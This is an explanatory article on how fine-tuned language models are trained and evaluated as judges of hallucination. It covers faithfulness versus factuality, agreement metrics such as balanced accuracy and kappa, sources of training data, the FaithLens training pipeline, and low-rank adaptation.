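# Fine-tuned language models as judges of hallucination: how reliable they are

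## What is a hallucination judge, and how is its reliability measured?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A hallucination is generated content that the source text does not support or that is factually false. The source text is the document or set of retrieved passages that the output is checked against. A hallucination judge is a model, usually a language model, that reads an output and decides whether it contains a hallucination. Researchers use judges to rank other models by how often they hallucinate, and companies want to use them in customer-facing products to catch bad answers before users see them. Without judges, people would have to do this checking.

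Researchers measure a judge's reliability by having people and the judge label the same set of outputs, then counting how often the two agree. The result depends a good deal on what the researchers treat as a hallucination and how they count agreement.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Hallucinations include faithfulness errors, which depart from the source text, and factuality errors, which depart from real-world facts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. In the first, a model summarises a passage that places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but writes that the river rises in "mountain ranges". Anyone who has the passage can catch this faithfulness error. In the second, a model answering a question about Thomas Edison credits him with the first practical telephone, which Alexander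 Graham Bell invented. Catching this factuality error takes knowledge from outside the conversation.

*HAD* (2025), a paper on detection models, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keep the same division, though its borders are less settled than this agreement suggests. Huang and colleagues also count a model as unfaithful when it answers a question it should have translated, or contradicts itself halfway through an equation. The judges described below mostly check for neither. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes several overlapping schemes and treats the lack of a common one as an obstacle to benchmarking.

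The two standards can give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the source, so someone who works on summaries might well flag it, while someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues want every test to declare in advance which reference world determines what is true and which source takes priority when two disagree. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims, or individual checkable statements, is false under that declaration.

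This settles the Holmes case but not the harder case of a claim that nothing confirms or refutes. In another of their examples, the retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, and a model gives it a population of two million. Liu and colleagues label that claim "unknown", and an unknown claim does not make an output a hallucination. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a judge of the same name, instead counts a claim as hallucinated if a reader cannot verify it from the document, just as if the document contradicted it. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents an earlier judge, also gives both kinds of claim one label, "unsupported". Older work called a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an addition to it an extrinsic hallucination. Judges that merge the two penalize an output as heavily for a true, harmless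 detail missing from the source as for a reversal of the source's meaning.

### What a judge receives and returns

A faithfulness judge checks whether a source text supports an output. It receives both, often together with the question that the output answers. In a typical instruction, from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), the judge is given a question, a context and an answer. It must return PASS if the context supports everything in the answer, or FAIL if the answer adds to the context or contradicts it, along with its confidence from 0 to 100. An incomplete or irrelevant answer can still pass. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) states that a wrong answer also passes if it matches the retrieved passages. It leaves out factuality because a user's documents may conflict with outside sources.

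Judges vary more in the form of their verdict than in their input. Vectara's HHEM judge takes a pair of texts and returns a number between 0 and 1. According to the announcement *HHEM v2*, a higher number means that the output is more likely to be consistent with its source. On its public leaderboard, Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The FaithLens judge writes an explanation and then a label. The judge in *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) gives each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) its own probability of support and uses the lowest one as the score for the whole answer. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) splits a response into claims, checks each against the context and general knowledge, and returns the fraction that pass, so its score mixes faithfulness with factuality.

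A judge can be very accurate on single claims and still be a poor filter for whole answers, so the meaning of a reliability figure depends on the size of the unit being judged. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that break into 26 to 41 separate facts. If a judge wrongly flagged only 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass an entirely sound text of 30 claims about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Real mistakes probably cluster, which makes the effect smaller.

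A human rater labels outputs as hallucinated or sound, and those labels serve as the reference for evaluating model judges. A prompted judge is a general model that follows an instruction like the one above, with no change to its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. A fine-tuned judge has had its weights trained further on examples of hallucinated and sound text. The two kinds of model judge can be hard to tell apart from their inputs and outputs, since both may read the same instruction and return the same PASS or FAIL.

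### Why people train judges

*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes human evaluation as still the gold standard, but slow, expensive and prone to subjective variation. ROUGE, a widely used family of scores, is a cheap alternative that measures how many words or word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. It ignores synonyms and gives connecting words the same weight as the words that carry the meaning.

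An example from Liu and colleagues shows where that goes wrong. An article reports that TechCorp had third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, "missing analyst expectations". The summary begins "TechCorp exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion". Eight of those ten words also occur in the article's first sentence, but "exceeded" reverses that sentence's meaning.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) compared a ROUGE-based score they built and a judge they trained against human verdicts on models' answers to 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score depended on whether an answer was closer to a known true answer or a known false one. On the answers of one small question-answering model, the score matched the human verdict 55% of the time, and the judge 87%. The gap was narrower on the answers of OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, at 89% for the score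 and 96% for the judge.

Prompting a large general model also avoids relying on word counts, and Malin and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators commonly correlate best with human judgement. The objections to them are mostly practical. The best-known ones run on their makers' servers, so every check costs money and sends the text to a third party, which Belyi and colleagues call "undesirable for privacy and security reasons" when customers' data is involved. *MiniCheck* reported agreement with human labels close to that of GPT-4, the best hosted model in its comparison, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

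A stronger reason to fine-tune a judge than accuracy alone is that fine-tuning can bring a small model, which an organisation can run on its own machines, up to roughly the standard of a large one. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on several benchmarks, including a new one with very long source texts, and found that a basic prompted judge performed competitively. All the detectors scored well below the maximum.

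### From entailment classifiers to reasoning judges

The idea of a trained judge owes much to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An entailment classifier can serve as a rough hallucination detector, with the source text as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis. SummaC, a 2022 system, adapted such classifiers to whole documents, though Si and colleagues find that the approach struggles with subtle and varied errors. Belyi and colleagues still started their own judge from the weights of an entailment classifier. In 2021, Lin and colleagues instead fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to label answers true or false. Their "GPT-judge" received only a question and an answer, with no source text, so it judged factuality. They report that it predicted human verdicts with 90–96% accuracy on answers from models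 absent from its training data, but with 80% accuracy on the longer answers that GPT-3 gave under one of their prompts. The training data also included every question in the benchmark, because Lin and colleagues did not intend the judge to work on other questions.

Specialised faithfulness judges came next. Vectara released HHEM in November 2023, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the public ranking that has used it to track models' hallucination rates since that year. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents found by a search.) MiniCheck, Luna and Lynx followed in 2024. Patronus AI's *Lynx* page now lists that judge as a retired product, though the research paper is still public. Many of these models returned only a label or score. From 2025, judges such as ClearCheck and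 FaithLens wrote out their reasoning about the evidence before giving a verdict; Lynx had earlier been trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. According to *Reasoning's Razor*, the extra reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce recall, the share of hallucinations that the judge catches, at the settings that matter most in use, a loss that a single accuracy figure would hide.

### Measuring agreement

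In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, human raters label 100 as hallucinated and 900 as sound. A judge flags 80 of the hallucinated answers and misses the other 20. It also flags 90 of the sound answers and passes the other 810. Every common measure of agreement is calculated from these four counts. The last column gives the same measures for a useless judge that passes every answer.

| Measure | Meaning | Working | The judge | Passes everything |
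|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers on which judge and raters agree | (80 + 810) / 1,000 | 89% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of hallucinated answers that the judge flags | 80 / 100 | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of sound answers that the judge passes | 810 / 900 | 90% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (80% + 90%) / 2 | 85% | 50% |
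| Precision | Share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated | 80 / (80 + 90) | 47% | undefined |
| F1 for "hallucinated" | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 80 / (170 + 100) | 59% | 0% |
| F1 for "sound" | The same, with "sound" as the label sought | 2 × 810 / (830 + 900) | 94% | 95% |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the two F1 scores | (59% + 94%) / 2 | 76% | 47% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would give | (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) | 0.53 | 0 |

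The useless judge scores one percentage point higher on accuracy than the other judge. It never catches a hallucination, but it is right 90% of the time because only 100 of the 1,000 answers are hallucinated. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from a coin toss, because that measure gives the 100 hallucinated answers as much total weight as the 900 sound ones.

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, leads to a similar conclusion. The judge flags 17% of answers and the raters flag 10%. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764 of the answers. Their actual agreement is 0.126 higher, which is about 53% of the remaining 0.236, so kappa is about 0.53. Precision matters to anyone who has to act on the flags. More than half of this judge's flags are wrong, even though it correctly passes nine in ten sound answers.

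A judge's accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. *TruthfulQA* compares its trained judge with a dummy metric that labels every answer false. When a prompt encouraged GPT-3 to answer untruthfully, the dummy matched human verdicts on 87.5% of answers, the ROUGE-based score on 84.8%, and the trained judge on 93.6%. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the dummy fell to 41.9% and the trained judge scored 95.1%. The judge's two accuracies are similar, but the second is far more impressive because it beats the dummy by 53 points rather than six. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) warns that precision, recall and F1 can also mislead when labels are this unbalanced.

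Test sets differ widely in their share of hallucinated answers. In the data that Belyi and colleagues assembled, 5% of the finance answers are hallucinated, while in the benchmark of Ravi and colleagues, half are, by design. If the judge in the table kept its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% on both sets, its precision would be about 30% on the first and 89% on the second, and its kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.70. Its balanced accuracy would be 85% on both. Balanced accuracy is therefore safer for comparing results across test sets, while precision at the expected rate of hallucination is a better guide to daily use.

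Papers also differ on which label is "positive", the one that precision and recall describe. In the table and below, the positive label is "hallucinated". *MiniCheck* and Si and colleagues code a supported claim as 1 and an unsupported one as 0, and HHEM likewise gives higher scores to supported claims. With "sound" as the positive label, the judge in the table would have a precision of 98% and a recall of 90%, instead of 47% and 80%. The choice doesn't affect accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro-F1 or kappa.

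When a judge returns a score, all of these figures depend on the threshold that turns the score into a label. With a stricter threshold, the judge catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. Some papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering. Calibration, the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often it is right, is a separate property that none of the measures in the table captures.

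All of these numbers measure agreement with reference labels, which do not always come from people. Belyi and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, to label one of their test sets, so it scores a perfect 1.0 in every subject area on that set. The other judges' scores there measure their agreement with GPT-4-turbo, which may differ from their agreement with people.

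## How is a language model trained to judge hallucination?

Each example used to train a judge consists of a source text, a claim and a label, either "supported" or "hallucinated". The model estimates P(label | source text, claim), the probability of each label given the source text and the claim. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the correct label gets a higher probability.

In an invented example, the source text is "The Ellery ferry carried 41,000 passengers in 2023. It carried 38,000 in 2024, when repairs closed the route for three months." The claim is "The Ellery ferry carried fewer passengers in 2024 because fares rose." The correct label is "hallucinated" because the source text supports the fall in passengers but does not mention fares.

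The usual training penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the correct label is "hallucinated", the penalty is 0.11 when the model gives that label a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives it 0.1. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Developers can update every weight this way or, with low-rank adaptation, train only a small set of added weights.

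### Scoring a verdict or writing one

A language model can be made to output labels by adding a classification head, a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the text into one number per label. Belyi and colleagues built their token-by-token judge this way, using a 440-million-parameter encoder, a model that processes text but does not generate it. They split each source text into windows, because many were too long for the model, and ran the judge on each window together with the full answer. A token's final probability of support is its highest across all windows.

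Without that step, the judge would flag a sound answer when different windows support different parts of it. Even with the step, the judge would still flag some sound answers. If the ferry's figures for 2023 and 2024 fell in different windows, no window would contain both of the figures needed to support "fewer passengers".

Other judges write their verdict as text. Training then applies the same penalty to each token of a target response, which can contain more than a label. The judges in *HAD* write the type of error, the words that contain it and a corrected output in one response. FaithLens, from Si and colleagues, also writes its reasoning before the explanation and the label. It therefore estimates P(explanation, label | source text, claim), and a poor explanation can make the label worse.

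*ANAH*, a paper on annotating hallucinations sentence by sentence, compares the two designs on the same data. The researchers trained open models of 7 and 20 billion parameters to sort sentences into four types, including "no hallucination". The judges that wrote their verdicts matched the human label on 78–82% of sentences, while those with a classification head matched it on 69–76%. The larger model with a classification head over-predicted "no hallucination", the most common label. It wrongly gave that label to 255 sentences, compared with 147 for the model of the same size that wrote its verdicts.

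This is decent evidence for written verdicts, but the writing judges also learned to quote the relevant passage and correct the error, which may explain some of their lead. When the researchers withheld the source text, the heads led by about three points. Heads also run much faster. Writing more does not always help, since in *HAD* a version that gave only a yes-or-no verdict beat the more detailed judge on several tests.

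Judges that follow written instructions can lose accuracy when the instructions are reworded. In *ANAH*, a judge trained on one wording lost 6.4 points of accuracy, on average, when the wording changed. Training on varied wordings reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

### One claim at a time, or the whole output

*MiniCheck* treats each sentence of an output as a claim and checks it against each available document separately. The sentence passes if any one document supports it, which assumes that no claim needs two documents at once. A developer can also split a sentence into smaller claims, all of which must pass for the sentence to pass. The ferry claim would become "The ferry carried fewer passengers in 2024", which passes, and "Higher fares caused the fall", which fails, so the original sentence would fail.

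Splitting shows readers where an error is, but it has not improved accuracy much. On *MiniCheck*'s benchmark, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Si and colleagues found that splitting raised FaithLens's macro-F1 by 0.2 points.

Labeling all the sentences of a summary in a single call, rather than one call per sentence, can save money. MiniCheck tested this with GPT-4 on two sets of dialogue summaries. Balanced accuracy barely changed (72.3% against 71.4% on one set, 79.7% against 79.9% on the other), and the cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. The saving depends on all the sentences sharing one source text, which they often don't when a system searches for evidence claim by claim.

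Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that a claim-level result depends on how the text was split, so results from different splitting rules are not interchangeable. Finer labels also carry more information for training. If one sentence in ten is wrong, a label on the whole answer does not identify which one.

### Examples that people have labelled

The most direct way to get training data is to collect real outputs and have people mark the errors. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this for 17,790 responses. Six models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarised news, and wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues from structured records. Two annotators independently labelled each response, marking every unsupported stretch of text. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields and were paid $25 an hour. They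 agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked spans, and responses on which they differed considerably went through a further review.

In all, 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination. In the ferry example, an annotator would mark "because fares rose" as baseless information, a separate category from a conflict with the source text. *LUMINA* (2025), a later detection paper, reports that the corpus is split into 15,090 training examples and 2,700 test examples. After fine-tuning on the training set, Llama-2-13B, an open model, reached an F1 of 78.7 on the test set, compared with 63.4 for prompted GPT-4-turbo, according to figures that Belyi and colleagues reproduce.

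A judge trained on such data learns the annotators' rules for what counts as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues counted a detail as hallucinated if the source text did not mention it, even if it was probably true. They also counted it as an error when a model treated an empty field, such as one for outdoor seating, as a "no". Both rules are defensible, and Niu and colleagues tagged the affected spans so that others could treat them differently. If a developer ignores the tags when training a judge, it will apply both rules in every case.

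The mix of training examples also affects the judge. More than half of the hallucinated responses in *RAGTruth* are venue overviews, where models often mishandled the structured records. Only about a tenth come from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The rest come from Llama-2 and Mistral models released in 2023, so a judge trained on the corpus is trained mostly on the mistakes of weak, now old models.

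Annotation time limits how quickly anyone can replace a labelled corpus. *ANAH* reports that careful sentence-by-sentence annotation typically takes each annotator 20 minutes per answer. It therefore used GPT-4 to draft the labels and people to correct them.

### Examples built to order

The MiniCheck team avoided most of that labour by having GPT-4 construct examples in a way that determined their labels. They used two procedures, one starting from claims and the other from documents.

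The first begins with a claim that a person wrote, such as "The Ellery ferry carried fewer passengers in 2024."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts. Here there is only one.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination: one gives 41,000 passengers for 2023, the other 38,000 for 2024.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences. The document and the claim form a "supported" example.
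4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, say the figure for 2023. If a check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information no longer establishes the fact, the result is an "unsupported" example.
5. For claims with several facts, the team merges different subsets of the facts into new claims. A document that lacks one fact still supports any claim that leaves that fact out.

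The same claim thus appears with both labels, depending on the document. To do well, a model has to compare the claim with the document rather than learn which phrasings sound suspicious.

The first procedure produces artificial documents, so the second starts with real ones. The team cuts a human-written document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each in a sentence. They then delete each chunk's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still have support. They also test each summary against the document's other two chunks, which may repeat some of the same facts.

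The two procedures yielded 14,000 examples, to which the team added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. Trained on all 35,000, their best model reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%. Without the constructed examples, accuracy fell to 59.9%. Restoring either half of them, about 7,000 examples, brought it back above 71%, recovering most of the lost accuracy.

They did so even though many of the labels were wrong. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples from each procedure and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreed labels matched 80% of the labels from the claim-first procedure and 78% from the document-first one, though with samples of 40 these figures could be off by roughly 12 points either way. Individual researchers' own labels matched the agreed ones only 85% and 88% of the time on average.

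Many of the disputed cases are about how much a reader may infer from the document. One claim was that a couple married in the Scottish village of Spean Bridge, but the document said only that they lived there after the wedding. A judge trained on such data learns to decide what a document implies as GPT-4 does.

### Errors inserted into sound text

A simpler approach is to insert an error into a correct output. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark made this way, explains that natural hallucinations are infrequent, hard to predict and costly to annotate, whereas the exact location of an inserted error is known. For example, a model given the correct sentence "The ferry carried fewer passengers in 2024, when repairs closed the route" and told to add baseless information might produce the claim about fares. The original sentence then serves as the correction.

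*HAD* applies this method with GPT-4o and 11 types of error. For each type, the researchers sampled 10,000 correct items and asked GPT-4o for five hallucinated versions of each. GPT-4o then checked them against a list of criteria, and 82.3% passed. The final training set has 90,172 examples, about two-thirds of them hallucinated.

When the researchers examined 1,240 of the constructed examples for use in a test set, only 66% passed. Some of the failures may still have contained a hallucination, since an error of the wrong type also failed. Even so, the check by the model that inserted the errors was less strict than the human check. The researchers repaired or discarded the faulty test examples, but they did not do the same for the training set.

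Even when the labels are accurate, inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted. Niu and colleagues give this as a reason for collecting natural responses. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on machine translation, cites an argument by Guerreiro and colleagues that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from real translation hallucinations. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes how a small detector trained on such errors learns the generator's style of hallucination. For example, if GPT-4o usually inserted errors by adding the word "because", a judge could score well by flagging sentences that contain it.

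An experiment by the MiniCheck team supports the worry. They trained one model on 7,000 examples made by inserting errors into summary sentences. It scored below chance on test examples from their claim-first procedure, which require a reader to combine sentences. A model trained on the same number of examples from their full document-first procedure beat every earlier system they tried on that test. The team made the test with its own methods, which favours its data, but this advantage does not easily explain a score below chance.

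The judges in *HAD* also often accepted inserted factual errors as correct, with F1 scores of 36 and 27 on the two types that contradict established knowledge. *HAD* attributes this mainly to gaps in the models' knowledge. The evidence against such an error is not in the input, and training on thousands of other errors does not provide it.

### Labels from a teacher model

Developers can also keep natural outputs but replace the human annotator with a larger model, the teacher. The smaller judge learns to reproduce the teacher's labels, a process known as distillation. Belyi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku answer questions from retrieved documents, then had GPT-4-turbo find the evidence for each sentence of each answer and judge the answer as a whole. When the overall verdict conflicted with the sentence-level evidence, GPT-4-turbo labelled the answer again, up to three times,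 after which fewer than 2% of examples still conflicted.

That procedure catches inconsistent labels from the teacher model but misses mistakes that the teacher makes both times. A judge that copies those mistakes scores higher on the test set that GPT-4-turbo also labelled.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026) measured such mistakes in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to label answers for training a detector, and checked its labels against the human labels in TruthfulQA. The model labeled 83 (8.5%) of the 980 correct answers as incorrect, and only four of the 873 incorrect answers as correct. The wrongly rejected answers were typically right but hedged or incompletely phrased.

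The 8.5% error rate may be slightly too low. Fujikawa and Sato rechecked every answer that GPT-5 mini first rejected, then discarded the 147 that passed the second check, so the rate excludes these doubtful cases.

Because the teacher's errors are mostly in one direction, they do more damage than its overall agreement of 95.3% suggests. If it labelled 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, it would flag nearly all of the 100 and about 76 of the 900 sound ones, so about 43% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but the teacher consistently marks down hedged answers, and a model trained on its labels is likely to learn to do the same. Fujikawa and Sato also warn that a detector could learn its labeller's quirks instead of learning to recognise factual errors.

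### FaithLens, step by step

Si and colleagues designed FaithLens's training method to handle unreliable machine-made data. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and public datasets of documents, claims and labels. Some of the examples came from MiniCheck's two procedures. The datasets had no explanations, so they used a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, to generate them.

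**Writing the explanations.** The teacher receives a source text and a claim, but not the dataset's label. It writes its reasoning, a shorter explanation and its own label. For the ferry claim, the explanation might be: "The source text reports a fall in passengers and three months of repairs, but gives no information about fares." The label is "hallucinated".

Three filters then select which examples to keep. In the formulas below, d is the source text, c the claim, r the teacher's reasoning, e the teacher's explanation and y the dataset's label.

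**Filtering for correct labels.** An example survives only if the teacher's label, ŷ, matches the dataset's:

ŷ = y

The ferry example passes the filter. If the teacher had wrongly answered "supported", the filter would have removed that verdict along with the reasoning and explanation given for it.

The filter depends on the accuracy of the dataset's labels, some of which also came from a model. Keeping only the labels that the dataset and the teacher agree on still helps, even though both make mistakes. If the dataset were right 80% of the time and the teacher 85%, with independent mistakes, about 96% of the labels they agreed on would be correct. The real figure is probably lower, because language models tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

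**Filtering for useful explanations.** The next test is whether the explanation makes the correct label easier to predict for the model that is about to be trained:

PPL(y | d, c, r, e) < PPL(y | d, c, r)

PPL stands for perplexity, which falls as the model gives the label a higher probability. For a label one token long, it is one divided by that probability. Suppose the model gives "hallucinated" a probability of 0.6 after reading the ferry text, the claim and the teacher's reasoning, and 0.8 once it also has the explanation. Perplexity falls from 1.67 to 1.25, so the example stays. Both sides of the formula include the reasoning, so the explanation has to add something beyond the reasoning.

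**Filtering for variety.** The label filter favours easy examples, because those are the ones a teacher gets right. To counter this, Si and colleagues group all the source–claim pairs by similarity of meaning and take the most central example of each of K groups as a probe. They then place the candidate example, s, in front of each probe as a worked demonstration. The candidate survives if it lowers the perplexity of the correct label for at least half of the probes:

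PPL(yᵢ | s, dᵢ, cᵢ, rᵢ, eᵢ) < PPL(yᵢ | dᵢ, cᵢ, rᵢ, eᵢ) for at least K/2 of the probes i

With ten probes, the ferry example would need to help on five to pass, perhaps including a meeting transcript or an encyclopedia entry. This is a somewhat odd test of variety, since an example of a rare error would fail if it helped only with errors of the same kind. Together, the filters cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

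**Supervised training.** The model now learns to reproduce the surviving responses in full. The loss is the cross-entropy penalty from before, extended over the reasoning, the explanation and the label:

L = −E[log M(r, e, y | d, c)]

M is the probability that the model gives to the whole response, and E is the average over the training set. Given the ferry text and claim, the model should now write a response close to the teacher's.

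**Reinforcement learning.** Imitation has limits. Si and colleagues found that a model at this stage easily memorises simple examples, and that its explanations can be correct but unclear. They therefore let it write its own responses and rewarded the good ones, using further public examples that need several steps of reasoning. Each response can earn one point for each of three things:

- **Verdict:** the label matches the dataset's.
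- **Explanation:** a "novice", the original Llama model without any of this training, reaches the correct label when it reads the source text, the claim and the explanation.
- **Format:** the response has the required tags around its parts.

The total reward is the sum, which ranges from 0 to 3. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model write several responses to the same claim and compares their rewards. If the ferry claim appeared at this stage, four responses might score as follows. The last column shows each response's advantage, which GRPO usually calculates by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

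| Response to the ferry claim | Verdict | Explanation | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hallucinated": the source text gives no information about fares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| "Hallucinated": the wording differs from the source text (the novice answers "supported") | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "Hallucinated": no information about fares, but with the tags missing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
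| "Supported": passengers fell from 41,000 to 38,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41 |

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For each response, GRPO maximises

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage and w is the response's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update. The clip stops the objective from rewarding a change in w beyond a small margin, ε. A further penalty applies if the model drifts far from the version that supervised training produced. When every response to a claim earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so claims that the model always gets right contribute almost nothing.

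The explanation reward scores free text without a human reader, but it measures whether an explanation leads the novice to the right label, which does not guarantee that the explanation is true. Simply stating that the source text does not support the claim, without saying why, might also earn the point.

After training, the judge receives only the source text and the claim. In the ferry example, it should return "hallucinated" with an explanation that points to the missing fares. Si and colleagues acknowledge that this takes longer than producing a label alone.

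### What each stage contributed

Si and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the judge to see which parts mattered. The table gives the average macro-F1 over 12 test sets and the standard deviation across them. A lower standard deviation means more even performance.

| Version | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 56.3 | 10.9 |
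| Plain fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 79.1 | 6.1 |
| FaithLens without any data filters | 81.2 | 6.7 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 6.0 |
| FaithLens without supervised training | 83.4 | 5.7 |
| FaithLens without the label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| FaithLens without the variety filter | 85.0 | 6.4 |
| FaithLens without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 5.1 |
| FaithLens without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 |
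| Full FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 22.8 points, most of the improvement. The starting model was unusually poor at the task, so that gain is larger than a developer should expect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, gained 11 points from the full FaithLens method, rising from 73.9 to 84.9.

The remaining 7.3 points, from 79.1 to 86.4, come from the explanations, the filters and reinforcement learning together. Data quality mattered more than quantity, since discarding nearly half the examples raised the score by 5.2 points with the rest of the method in place. The label filter helped the most of the three filters, and removing it alone lowered the score by 2.9 points. The variety filter improved consistency more than it improved the average score. Without it, the standard deviation rose from 4.6 to 6.4.

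The explanation filter raised the verdict score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, since the table does not show how much scores vary between training runs. The filter improved the explanations more. GPT-4.1 graded them at 90.4 out of 100 with the filter and 83.4 without it.

These contributions overlap. Removing the filters lowers the score by 5.2 points and removing reinforcement learning lowers it by 3.8, together more than the full method's 7.3-point advantage over plain fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage reached 83.4, slightly higher than the 82.6 for supervised training alone. A developer with clean labels and a limited budget could probably skip one of the two stages and lose three or four points.

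## What does low-rank adaptation change?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's own weights unchanged and trains only a small added set, called an adapter. The training data and the cross-entropy penalty stay the same. Adjusting fewer numbers reduces the memory training needs and limits how far the model can move from its starting point.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by several of them. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA keeps W frozen and puts

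W + (α/r)BA

in its place. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The developer chooses the rank r, usually a small number, and the constant α, which controls how strongly the adapter acts. Training adjusts only A and B.

Matrices of 4096 by 4096 are common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At rank 16, the count for one of them is:

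- **Full fine-tuning:** 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 trained numbers
- **LoRA:** (4096 × 16) + (16 × 4096) = 131,072 trained numbers, or 0.78% as many

The price is that LoRA can make only certain kinds of change. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. If B is (1, 0, 2) and A is (3, −1, 0), their product is:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | 0 |

In a rank-1 update to a 3×3 matrix, every row is a multiple of the single row A, so six numbers determine all nine entries. At rank 16, every row of the update is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. LoRA therefore works well only if the new task needs a fairly simple change to each matrix.

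Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. After training, a developer can either add (α/r)BA to W permanently, which gives an ordinary model that runs at the usual speed, or keep the adapter separate so that it is easy to remove or swap.

### Storing the frozen model in 4 bits

Full fine-tuning needs memory for much more than the weights. The usual training algorithm, Adam, also stores a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains. In a common set-up, the total is about 16 bytes per weight, or 208 GB for a model with 13 billion weights. With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and running averages, but the frozen model still takes up 26 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight.

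QLoRA, short for quantised LoRA, reduces those 26 GB to about 6.5 GB by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits. The software divides the weights into small blocks, rescales each block to a common range and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 values. In the usual format, called NF4, those values lie closer together near zero, where most weights fall. When a layer does a calculation, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits. The adapter stays at the higher precision. Rounding loses some detail, but the adapter can make up for part of the loss because it trains on top of the rounded weights.

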